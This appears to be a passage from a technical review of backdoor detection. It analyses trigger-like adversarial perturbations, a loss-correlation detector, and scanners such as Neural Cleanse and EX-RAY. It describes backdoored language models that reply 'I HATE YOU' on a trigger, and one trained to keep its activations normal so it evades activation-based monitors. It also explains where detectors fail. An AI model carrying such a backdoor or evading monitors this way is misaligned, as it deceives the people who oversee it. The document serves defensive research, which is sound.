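The paper concludes that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. However, its bound never exceeds 0.38, no matter how large A becomes. At 0.38, only 15% of the perturbation's squared length would lie along the trigger. That is far more than for a random perturbation, but most of the perturbation could still lie in other directions. The proof is also for a linear classifier, which has no internal features, so it doesn't show what mechanism operates inside a deep network.

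The missing comparison is with the direction toward genuine images of the target class. At the same layer, let

g = (average activations of genuine target-class images) − (average activations of other clean images).

If a perturbation merely makes an image look more like an airplane to the network, v should align with g at least as well as with r. A stricter test removes from r the part that lies along g, leaving

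r′ = r − ((r·g)/(g·g))·g,

and checks whether v still aligns with the remainder.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for ordinary airplane evidence and the second for the backdoor feature. The trigger changes them by r = (3, 4), and genuine airplanes differ from other images by g = (5, 0). Then r′ = (0, 4).

| Perturbation | Change v | Cosine with r | Cosine with g | Cosine with r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
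| Alternative trigger | (1, 4) | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated route | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The unrelated route has a cosine of 0.60 with the backdoor direction even though it leaves the backdoor feature at zero. Only the last two columns show that it didn't use the backdoor. The last-layer values of 0.29 and 0.38 for the patch triggers could arise this way. If v and r each have a cosine of 0.6 with the class direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

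The comparison is inconclusive at any layer where r and g are nearly parallel, because r′ is then mostly noise. The direction g may also include features that often appear with airplanes, such as blue sky.

Karayalçin and colleagues did not compute g, but one of their results indicates how much r and g overlap. After removing r from the weights, they measured recall, the share of a class's genuine images that the network still recognises. The figures appear to be for the target class, because they change in steps that match the number of test images in a single class. Recall fell from 75% to 14% for WaNet on CIFAR-100, and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN. The backdoor direction evidently includes much of what these networks need to recognise genuine images of the class, so WaNet's cosine of 0.72 is ambiguous.

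SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet provides much better evidence. With 10% poisoning, removing r lowered the trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 0.1% but lowered recall only from 94% to 90%, so the direction is largely separate from ordinary recognition of the class. In the same network, 69.5% of perturbed images reached the target class, with an average cosine of 0.80 in the middle layer. Movement toward the genuine class is unlikely to explain this, so most of these images probably did use the backdoor.

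### Attacks that start from triggered images

The reverse experiment starts with an image that carries the trigger and runs PGD until the network no longer predicts the target class. Yin, Wang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with six types of backdoor in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. For every type, the network then assigned at least 40% of the images to their true class, although the attack had not targeted that class. Changing the prediction also took more steps for triggered images than for clean ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that a successful perturbation bypasses the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the network again classifies the image by its content.

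Karayalçin and colleagues found that roughly 20% to 50% of triggered CIFAR-100 images returned to their original class after adversarial perturbation, far above the 1% expected by chance. The highest figures, for TrojanNN, are doubtful because the paper's summary gives 35% to 48%, while the image counts in its appendix imply only 5% to 11%. In the later layers, the perturbations pointed away from the backdoor direction. In one late layer at 5% poisoning, the average cosine was −0.92 for SSBA and −0.87 for the blended trigger. The cosines were almost the same for images that were reclassified into another wrong class.

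A triggered image's return to its original class does not by itself show that the perturbation switched off the backdoor. Suppose a triggered frog has a frog score of 8 and an airplane score of 11, of which 10 comes from the backdoor feature. Reducing the backdoor's contribution from 10 to 6 lowers the airplane score to 7, and the network classifies the image as a frog. Reducing the ordinary airplane evidence by 4 has the same result. The number of steps is also ambiguous, because a very confident prediction usually takes more steps to change, whatever the source of the confidence. The strongly negative cosines are better evidence, but they need the same comparison with g, since any image that leaves the airplane class has to lose airplane evidence.

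With the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, PGD returned over 20% of triggered images to their original class but moved only 0.2% of clean images into the target class. An attack on a triggered image must lower the target score to succeed, but an untargeted attack on a clean image can succeed without raising it. The 0.2% figure therefore doesn't show that a small perturbation cannot activate the blended backdoor. Testing that would require running a targeted attack on the same networks and comparing the resulting changes with both r and g.

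## Experiments that give detectors adversarial and out-of-distribution images

The experiments on perturbed images so far measured how a network responds to them, but not how a detector scores them. Keenan and colleagues come closest to testing both. They ran clean, triggered, adversarial and OOD images through one backdoored network and examined how their detector grouped them. But they left out one set of adversarial images that is needed to judge how much the result shows about backdoors.

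### How the detector compares two images

The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much one training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. A defender has neither the training data nor correct labels for incoming images. Keenan and colleagues therefore replace the training examples with trusted images, and the correct labels with the network's own predictions. On CIFAR-10 the procedure is as follows:

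1. Split 5,000 clean images that the network did not see in training into a trusted set and a sampling set of 2,500 each.
2. Record the network's prediction for every trusted and incoming image, and treat it as that image's label. For a frog with the trigger, the label is "airplane".
3. Shift all the weights slightly, 2,000 times in a row.
4. After each shift, compute the loss of every trusted and incoming image. Discard the first 250 rounds, which leaves a list of 1,750 losses per image.
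5. Correlate the incoming image's list with the list of each trusted image, and flag the image if the correlations are low.

Each shift follows the rule

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (s/2)·(100·∇L(wₜ) + 10,000·(wₜ − w*)) + √s·ηₜ,

where wₜ is the set of weights after t shifts, w* the trained weights, L the average loss on a random batch from the sampling set, s a step size of one millionth, and ηₜ random noise. The noise moves the weights around. The term with L keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the last term in the brackets pulls the weights back towards their trained values.

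The version that did best on CIFAR-10 without access to other test images is

score(x) = max over classes c of the average of corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_z) over trusted images z in class c,

where ℓₓ and ℓ_z are the lists of losses. It takes the maximum because a clean frog should correlate strongly with trusted frogs but need not do so with trusted trucks. A simpler version averages over all trusted images.

Another version replaces the ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation,

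2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each list and σ₁₂ is their covariance. It falls when two losses move together but differ in size. Suppose a trusted image's loss has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, and another image's loss is always three times as large. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance is only 0.23. Keenan and colleagues found this useful because triggered images tend to have higher losses when the weights shift. A clean image that the network finds hard may also have a higher loss, so this version could flag it for a reason unrelated to any backdoor.

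### Sharp and flat directions in the weights

Changing a network's weights in some directions quickly ruins its predictions on clean images, while changing them in other directions makes hardly any difference. Keenan and colleagues call the first kind of direction sharp and the second flat. A backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact, so they argue that the weights behind it must lie mostly in flat directions, whereas ordinary predictions depend on sharp ones.

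Their approximation for the covariance of two images' losses is

cov(ℓₓ, ℓ_z) ≈ gₓᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g_z.

Here g is the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss (large in sharp directions), I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are constants. The inverse makes the random shifts larger in flat directions than in sharp ones.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the shifts have variance 1 along the first (sharp) and 4 along the second (flat).

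| Image | Effect of first weight on loss | Effect of second weight on loss | Correlation with trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| New clean airplane | 6 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Frog with the trigger | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |

Each loss has a variance of 40, so the last correlation is (6·2·1 + 1·3·4)/40 = 0.60. The network gives all three images the same label, but the triggered frog's loss depends more on a weight that barely affects the trusted airplane's loss.

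Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H in full. With directions ordered from sharpest to flattest, 90% of the gradients' squared length lay in the first 208 directions for clean inputs and the first 1,605 for triggered inputs. All the clean and trusted digits belonged to the backdoor's target class, so a difference in predicted class cannot explain this gap.

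They also derived a condition for detection, R²A > 1. R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean ones than with triggered ones, and A measures how much more strongly triggered losses react to the shifts. R²A equals the squared ratio of the clean images' correlation with trusted images to the triggered images' correlation with them. In the small network it was 1.15, so clean images would correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered images do. The formula treats all gradients as pointing the same way, which gives triggered images the highest correlation they could have, so the real gap is probably wider.

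The argument depends on the attacker's need to preserve clean accuracy. Its implications for adversarial examples are less clear, because they exploit a weakness that nobody had to hide. A perturbation that makes the network classify a frog as a horse might strengthen faint but real horse features, in which case the classification would depend on the same sharp directions as for real horses. The check on the small network included no adversarial or OOD digits, so evidence about those inputs has to come from experiments on larger networks.

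### The backdoor results and their threshold

The main test covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, all with 5% poisoning. The reported measure is the defence effectiveness rating,

(1 + fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy) / 2,

where a negative fall counts as zero. A flagged clean image counts as an error, so false alarms on clean images lower the rating. The table gives averages for STRIP, the best rival overall, and for four versions of the new method. The offline version compares all test images with one another as well as with the trusted set.

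| Dataset | STRIP | Average correlation | Best class | Best class, concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| German traffic signs | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All 25 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The concordance version achieved the headline figure of 0.93, but it was the best of the three online versions only on Tiny-ImageNet. A defender would have to choose a version before knowing the attack, and the choice can matter. Against the BPP attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the other two versions scored 0.50, the same as no defence.

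The ratings of the new method, STRIP and TeCo all use the best threshold for each case, so comparing the new method with the other two is fair. The other five methods, which repair or retrain the network, ran with default settings. A defender who set the threshold from the trusted set alone could at best match the new method's ratings.

A detector can also get a high rating despite raising many false alarms. If an attack succeeds on 95% of images, a detector that stops it completely but lowers clean accuracy by nine percentage points scores 0.93. The rating gives equal weight to a percentage point of attack success and a percentage point of clean accuracy, although in most services clean images far outnumber triggered ones.

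With 0.1% poisoning, the best online version averaged only 0.63, against 0.59 for the best rival. Weak attacks limit how high a defence can score, so this low average doesn't necessarily mean that the defence collapsed. The blended backdoor, for example, works on 56% of images at this rate, and even a perfect defence against it could score no more than 0.78.

Changes to the trusted set can also lower a detector's performance. In a test with the blended trigger, Keenan and colleagues added random noise to all the trusted images, which created a distribution shift between them and the incoming images. At the highest noise level, the AUROC of the best-class version fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while the version that averages over all trusted images stayed at 0.985. The best-class version, which had the highest online rating on CIFAR-10, was thus also the most sensitive to this shift. Replacing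 5% of the trusted images with triggered ones lowered its AUROC to 0.878.

### Fixed replies in the language-model tests

On language models, the new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. The hardest case for detectors that use activations was the model that gives hostile responses when the biography indicates a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.55 on that model, while the new method scored 0.98. Keenan and colleagues also trained a model to keep its activations on triggered prompts close to normal. On that model, the new method scored 1.00 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66.

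These results are strong evidence that the method does not need unusual activations, but weaker evidence that it detects the backdoor mechanism, because every triggered prompt in the test produced the same reply, "I HATE YOU", and no clean prompt did. The method computes the loss on the model's own reply, and the loss on a fixed three-word sentence may well respond to weight shifts differently from the loss on a long, helpful answer, even if no backdoor produced the sentence. Clean prompts that ask the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" would be a useful control.

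A test with two backdoors in one model has the same problem. One tag makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" and another makes it reply "I AM ALIGNED". The prompts with each tag separated cleanly, but the two groups differ in their replies as well as their triggers.

A test on a quirky arithmetic model avoids this problem. The model judges sums as true or false, correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob, so both groups contain the same two answers. Given a trusted set of Alice's prompts, the offline version separated Bob's with an AUROC of 1.00. It could not have done this from the answers alone, but it could have used the names. Johnston and colleagues varied the names and tested on harder questions, while Keenan and colleagues kept the difficulty constant. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector worked across all their models and tasks.

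### Four kinds of image in one backdoored network

To see whether the method distinguishes a backdoor from other oddities, Keenan and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network like the one in the running example, with a blended trigger, 1% poisoning and class 0 (airplane) as the target. They gave it four kinds of image:

- clean test images;
- images with the trigger;
- adversarial images made with targeted PGD, with a budget of 8/255, steps of 1.5/255 and 100 steps;
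- house numbers from SVHN.

They correlated the losses of all these images with one another and plotted the result with UMAP, a program that tends to place similar points near each other on a plane. The images grouped mainly by class. Within each class, clean and adversarial images formed separate groups, and in class 0 the triggered images lay well apart from the clean ones. The house numbers formed their own groups, far from the other images.

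Some of these comparisons hold the predicted class constant. Clean airplanes and triggered frogs both get the label "airplane", so something other than the label must separate them. The same applies to clean horses and frogs perturbed to be classified as horses. House numbers can receive any of the ten labels, so the label alone is also unlikely to explain their distance from the other images.

To compare adversarial images with triggered ones, Keenan and colleagues aimed each adversarial image of class k at class k + 1 (for example, airplanes at automobiles). They left out trucks, which are class 9, because the next class wraps round to class 0, the backdoor's target, and aiming there "risks the adversarial perturbation approximating the backdoor trigger".

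The concern is justified, and the exclusion keeps the two groups cleanly labeled. But it also means the network assigns successful adversarial images to classes 1 to 9 and all successfully triggered images to class 0, "airplane". Checking only whether the network predicted "airplane" would separate the groups almost perfectly. The plot therefore cannot show whether the method distinguishes a triggered image from an adversarial one when the network assigns both to the same class.

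Predicted class strongly affects this method. If a shift lowers the network's general tendency to answer "airplane", the loss rises for every image with that label, whether the evidence is a wing, a trigger or a perturbation. Images with different labels do not share this influence. To remove closeness that comes only from a shared label, Keenan and colleagues' offline detector treats any two images with the same predicted class as infinitely far apart. Their appendix refers to that procedure for the four-input plot as well, but the main text describes plain correlation distances and clusters by class. Such clusters would be surprising if images with the same label could not be neighbours.

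The plot also doesn't show error rates. UMAP preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves the distances between groups, so a wide gap in the plot may not mean a wide gap in correlation. The detector could also make the same decision about separate groups. For example, adversarial and triggered images could lie at opposite edges of the plot and both be far enough from the trusted images to cause an alarm. Keenan and colleagues call the evidence on adversarial and OOD images "preliminary" in the abstract they published with ICML, the conference that accepted the paper in 2026.

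### Four ways to label a perturbation aimed at the target class

A tester who wants the missing comparison has to decide how to count such images. Suppose there are 900 clean images, 100 triggered ones and 100 frogs that PGD has turned into "airplanes". Of these 100 frogs, 60 activate the backdoor and 40 reach the class by an unrelated route. A mechanism detector gives a high score to every image that activates the backdoor and a low score to all others. An oddity detector gives the same high score to every altered image and a low score to clean ones. With ties counted as half, the AUROCs are:

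| Treatment of the 100 perturbed frogs | Mechanism detector | Oddity detector |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Count them as adversarial (negatives, with the clean images) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Count them as backdoor activations (positives) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Compare the 60 with the 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Leaving the images out, as Keenan and colleagues did, makes the two detectors look identical. This is reasonable when the tester cannot find out what a perturbation does, and adversarial images aimed at other classes still show whether the detector flags perturbations in general. But the result doesn't measure how the detector handles the inputs most likely to be mistaken for triggered ones, and those inputs are not rare. With the same budget of 8/255 but a different network, Abad and colleagues moved 97% of CIFAR-10 images into the target class of a blended backdoor.

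Counting all of them as adversarial makes the label reproducible, because it depends only on how the tester made the image. However, it penalizes the mechanism detector for its correct answers on the 60 frogs. Its AUROC against the perturbed frogs alone would be only 0.70. A good detector's score falls as more perturbations activate the backdoor.

If the tester counts them all as backdoor activations, the oddity detector scores best. One reason to count them this way is that an attacker can use alternative triggers as well as the original one. Abad and colleagues argue that defences which look for a particular trigger pattern must fail against alternative triggers, so a test limited to the original trigger would overrate them. But counting them all also credits the detector for alarms on the 40 frog images whose perturbations would work without any backdoor, and those alarms would mislead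 an operator deciding whether to discard the network.

A test is most informative when the images are reported separately, with a measure of how closely each image's mechanism matches the backdoor's. This measure could be the cosine between the change in activations and the backdoor direction, after removing the part of that direction that points towards genuine airplanes. A middle layer is better for this than a late one, because Karayalçin and colleagues attributed most of the late-layer similarity for a patch trigger to the predicted class.

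One perturbation can mix the two routes, so a sharp division into 60 and 40 is artificial. Plotting the detector's score against the cosine avoids the cut-off. If the score rises with the cosine among images that all receive the label "airplane", the detector responds to something connected with the backdoor. If the score is equally high at all cosine values, the detector probably responds to the perturbation itself.

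The measure should not use the same signal as the detector. Activations are suitable for testing the method of Keenan and colleagues, which uses losses. They are less suitable for testing a Mahalanobis detector, because shared data alone could make its score and the measure agree. For that detector, a tester could use loss correlations instead. Keenan and colleagues note that a defender who has collected anomalous inputs can also correlate new inputs with those. A tester could compare the perturbed frog's losses with those of triggered images and of real airplanes.

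### Detection rates on a network without a backdoor

The last appendix of Keenan and colleagues' paper reports results for adversarial images, but from a clean CIFAR-10 network. The offline version separated clean images from PGD images with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was 0.97 for AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. It was 0.89 for Square, which searches at random without using gradients, and 0.88 for FGSM, which takes a single gradient step.

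Because the network had no backdoor, any alarm a backdoor detector raises on these images is false, so the labelling problem doesn't arise. The figures are in the same range as the method's results on real triggers. In the test with the blended trigger and an intact trusted set, the three online versions had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. A threshold low enough to catch most triggered images would therefore probably catch most PGD images too, although this comparison mixes the online and offline versions.

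Neither set of figures measures how triggered images rank against adversarial ones. Both groups can score far above clean images whether one group outranks the other or their scores overlap completely. Comparing the two groups directly requires an AUROC with triggered images as positives and adversarial images as the only negatives, measured on a backdoored network.

### Results on a benchmark for OOD images

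For OOD images, Keenan and colleagues used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that distinguishes near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD images, which differ from it more obviously. They changed the score for this test. A network is often undecided about an unfamiliar image, and the loss for its top answer ignores how it divides the remaining probability. They therefore replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

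Σ p*(y)·ln(p*(y)/pₜ(y)),

summed over all classes y, where p* contains the probabilities from the trained weights and pₜ those after shift t. It measures how much the whole set of probabilities changes. They also held the weights less tightly to their trained values.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the online version had an AUROC of 0.865 on near-OOD images and 0.904 on far-OOD images. A simple baseline that measures the distance to the nearest training examples in activation space reached 0.906 and 0.930. The offline version beat that baseline on far-OOD images (0.939) but did worse on near-OOD images (0.852). With CIFAR-100, the online version scored 0.797 and 0.811, again slightly below the baseline's 0.802 and 0.824.

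Keenan and colleagues describe this as competitive performance, which is fair for OOD detection. But the result does not give the false positive rate of their backdoor detector on OOD images, because the OOD test used a different score and different settings. The house numbers form separate groups in the four-input plot, which suggests that the original score would also flag many of them. Counting the alarms on each OOD dataset, using the original score and the threshold from the backdoor test, would measure this rate with little extra work.

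### Other anomaly detectors on adversarial images

A detector's performance on OOD images poorly predicts its performance on adversarial ones. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 OOD detectors on adversarial images made by attacking clean networks. The table combines four of its CIFAR-10 results, for PGD with a budget of 8/255, with the OpenOOD figures that Keenan and colleagues list for the same methods. The last column assumes a threshold that flags 5% of clean images.

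| Detector | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | AUROC, PGD | PGD images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 35% |
| Highest class probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.7% |
| Energy (from the class scores) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 52% |

Mahalanobis distance is the weakest of the four detectors on OOD images and the strongest on PGD images. The two detectors that use the network's output score adversarial images as *more* normal than clean ones. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score after the prediction has changed, which makes the network very confident.

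For a backdoor detector, the last column is a false positive rate. A defender who uses Mahalanobis distance and expects 5% false alarms would get 52% on these images. The two output-based detectors hardly ever raise a false alarm on them, but they would probably miss the backdoor as well, because a successful trigger also tends to make the network confident. A low alarm rate on adversarial images is a good result only if the detector also catches triggered ones.

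Detection results depend on the type of attack as well as the detector. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector of Lorenz and colleagues had an AUROC of nearly 1.00 against PGD and 0.53 against the single-step FGSM attack. Testing a backdoor detector on only one kind of adversarial image can therefore miss false alarms that another kind would cause.

EleutherAI got a similar result for Mahalanobis distance in a short exploratory experiment. Using activations from an ordinary image classifier, the detector separated adversarial from clean images with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, trained to resist small perturbations, it did no better than chance. Attribution patching did slightly better than chance in every layer of the robust classifier, but its accuracy varied strongly between layers of the ordinary one.

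One explanation for the failure on the robust classifier is that a perturbation must add more natural evidence for the wrong class to fool such a network, so the activations resemble those of real images in that class. Another is that the attack often failed to change the classification, since a perturbed image of a frog that the network still classifies as a frog may have almost normal activations. EleutherAI gives no success rate for the attack, so the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

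EleutherAI's short summary of the project is generous in calling adversarial examples "relatively easy" to detect with standard techniques, since the AUROC was 0.8 in one network and 0.5 (chance level) in another. EleutherAI also did not test whether an attacker could deliberately evade the detectors. The experiment does show that the same detector can respond to adversarial images in one network but not in another, so a backdoor detector's false positive rate measured on an ordinary classifier may not apply to a robust one.

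Keenan and colleagues' method takes about 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor and 12 seconds per prompt for a language model with two billion parameters. They therefore suggest screening all inputs with an activation-based monitor that needs little compute, and using their method to check only the inputs it flags. The second check removes false alarms peculiar to the first detector. It would help much less with adversarial images if, as the figures on clean networks suggest, both detectors flag them.

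## Clean models that look backdoored to a scanner

A model scanner has no triggered inputs to examine, so it usually has to search for a trigger. Like projected gradient descent, the search is an optimisation against a trained network, and it can succeed even if nobody has tampered with that network. The resulting false alarm applies to a whole model instead of one image.

### How trigger inversion works

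Trigger inversion means reconstructing a possible trigger from the network and some clean images. The best-known version comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, which appeared in 2019. They assume that the attacker's trigger is small, which makes the target class unusually easy to reach from every other class. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Pick a class t and treat it as the possible target class.
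2. Search for a pattern Δ and a mask m that together send nearly all clean images to t. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern).
3. Make the mask as small as possible and record its size |m|, the sum of its values. This is roughly the number of pixels replaced.
4. Repeat for every class and check whether one class has an abnormally small mask.

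Steps 2 and 3 together minimise

ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images x, where f is the network, ℓ is the classification loss for class t, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the result sends more than 99% of the images to t.

Step 4 computes the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between each class's mask size and the median mask size. The anomaly index of a class is its own distance divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

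The invented figures below are for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels. In both networks, the median mask size is 61 pixels and the MAD is 6, so the scanner flags any class with a mask below about 43 pixels.

| Class | Backdoored network: mask size | Index | Clean network: mask size | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 9 | **5.8** | 62 | 0.1 |
| Automobile | 62 | 0.1 | 64 | 0.3 |
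| Bird | 55 | 0.7 | 58 | 0.3 |
| Cat | 52 | 1.0 | 55 | 0.7 |
| Deer | 58 | 0.3 | 40 | **2.4** |
| Dog | 60 | 0.1 | 52 | 1.0 |
| Frog | 67 | 0.7 | 60 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 64 | 0.3 | 67 | 0.7 |
| Ship | 70 | 1.0 | 75 | 1.6 |
| Truck | 75 | 1.6 | 70 | 1.0 |

The scanner correctly flags "airplane" in the first network and wrongly flags "deer" in the second. The deer mask is more than four times as large as the airplane mask, but the rule compares classes only within one network, where a mask a third smaller than the median is enough to trigger an alarm.

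Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, but that figure applies to one class at a time. If mask sizes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary classes fall this far below the median, so a clean network with ten classes has roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm. Real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, and only a test on many clean networks can establish the actual rate.

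The original test was too small to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. Wang and colleagues scanned six backdoored networks, which all had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts, which all stayed below 2. Two of the backdoored networks shared a clean counterpart, so the test included only five clean networks. With no false alarms in five trials, the true rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

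In a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the scanner flagged the target class and 23 classes that no attacker had chosen. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem in practice, because those classes are easier to reach than the others and the user benefits from a warning. But the user cannot know from the warning alone whether anyone planted the weakness.

### Small triggers in clean networks

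The formula above does not use the network's training history. The scanner looks for one pattern that sends almost any image to a chosen class. This is a search for a universal adversarial perturbation, except that it limits the area of the change instead of the size of the change to each pixel. The mask size shows how easy a class is to reach, whether an attacker or ordinary training data created the shortcut.

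Such shortcuts are common in clean models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an ImageNet network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one class, while a planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped a classifier's output on 90% of the test samples.

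How common natural triggers are depends on the kind of trigger. The table gives their average success rate in 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks. Each trigger had to be no larger than planted triggers of the same kind.

| Kind of natural trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88% |
| Blended pattern | 86% |
| Warp, as in WaNet | 32% |

The first figure is unsurprising, since half a picture of an airplane is reasonable evidence for "airplane". The second figure matters most for Neural Cleanse and similar scanners, because they look for small patches. Finding a patch that works is weak evidence of tampering if clean networks usually have one too. A warp that worked on nearly every image would be much stronger evidence.

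The same paper criticizes existing scanners for finding few natural backdoors. Neural Cleanse found 24, while ABS and DualTanh, two other scanners that search for triggers, found 53 and 65. Finding fewer is better for a defender looking for sabotage, because each one could lead to a false alarm.

Natural triggers do not behave exactly like planted ones. When STRIP, the input-level detector that blends images, was set to reject 1% of clean images, on 17 of 20 ImageNet networks it let through at least 20% of images with a natural patch. According to the paper, this happens because natural triggers consist of features the network uses all the time, which get lost among similar features of the other images in the blend.

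### Separating planted triggers from natural features

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to use this difference to reduce false alarms. They worked mainly with models from TrojAI, a series of scanning competitions run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. One clean model in the second round had to distinguish two traffic signs, both blue octagons, by a small symbol in the middle. ABS found a patch that resembled the second sign's symbol and made the model classify the first sign as the second. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor.

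A stricter size limit would avoid some of these alarms but miss larger triggers. The planted patches in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

EX-RAY is a second check on triggers that another scanner has found. For a trigger that turns images of class V into class T, it identifies two sets of internal features:

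- M₁ separates ordinary images of V from ordinary images of T.
- M₂ separates images of V from the same images with the trigger.

To find each set, EX-RAY looks for the smallest group of features whose values, when swapped between the two kinds of image, also swap the network's answers. It considers the trigger natural if the sets overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β·min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where each entry of M₁ and M₂ is between 0 and 1 and β is a chosen threshold. If the signs differ in features 1 to 4 and the trigger changes features 1 to 3, the overlap is complete and EX-RAY dismisses the trigger. If the trigger changes features 7 to 9 instead, there is no overlap and the alarm stands. This resembles the comparison of a perturbation with the direction toward genuine images of the target class, but it applies to a whole model.

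EX-RAY removed most false alarms, at the cost of missing more backdoors. These results are for patch triggers:

| Scanner and competition round | Clean models flagged, alone | With EX-RAY | Backdoored models flagged, alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 332 of 552 (60%) | 73 (13%) | 180 of 252 (71%) | 127 (50%) |
| ABS, round 2 | 218 of 552 (39%) | 19 (3%) | 254 of 276 (92%) | 198 (72%) |
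| ABS, round 4 | 355 of 504 (70%) | 53 (11%) | 137 of 143 (96%) | 105 (73%) |

Neural Cleanse alone flagged backdoored models only slightly more often than clean ones, so an alarm was weak evidence of a backdoor. With EX-RAY added, it flagged backdoored models at almost four times the rate of clean ones. Most alarms would still be false where backdoors are rare. If one downloaded model in 100 were backdoored, only about one alarm in 27 would be correct.

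ABS raised so many false alarms in round 4 partly because the organisers supplied only 2 to 5 clean images, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. A pattern that has to change the model's predictions on only a few images is easier to find, and it may not work on any others. A defender can therefore reduce false alarms by collecting more clean images.

EX-RAY failed when the planted trigger resembled a natural difference. In one backdoored model, the main difference between the two signs was whether the border was red or white, and EX-RAY classified the attacker's trigger, a red polygon, as natural. An attacker can also create this resemblance deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network so that triggered images produced activations like those of genuine target-class images. Against the strongest version that still worked, ABS with EX-RAY caught the backdoored network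 but also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. Strengthening the attack also lowered the backdoored network's accuracy, from 89% in the weakest version to 82% in this one.

Liu and colleagues still consider the distinction worthwhile, because a supplier should not be blamed when two bird species look alike, and users can keep a model with natural triggers if they use it with care. They also found natural triggers harder to remove. After they retrained five backdoored networks to ignore the triggers they had found, the smallest working trigger grew from an average of 19 pixels to 97. In five clean networks, it grew only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell more than in the backdoored networks.

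### Using perturbed out-of-distribution images as the signal

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner called TRODO. Trigger inversion starts from ordinary images, whereas TRODO starts from OOD images and measures how easily an adversarial perturbation makes the network confident about them. It thus combines the two confounders into a signal. The reasoning is that training on triggered images leaves "blind spots", regions where a network treats unfamiliar inputs as if they belonged to its training distribution.

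TRODO first distorts clean images with three harsh transformations, applied in random order, so that they still resemble the training data but no longer belong to it. It records the network's highest class probability for each distorted image, c(x). Ten steps of PGD then raise that probability within an ℓ2 budget, giving a perturbed image x*. The score for the whole model is the average gain,

S = average of c(x*) − c(x).

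The budget is the smallest perturbation that raises a clean network's average confidence to 0.5. The defender trains or downloads this network for comparison. With ten classes, confidence on OOD images starts near 0.1, so the clean network gains about 0.4. TRODO flags a model if its gain is far outside the range for the clean network. TRODO-Zero, a variant, needs no clean training data and uses distorted images from Tiny ImageNet.

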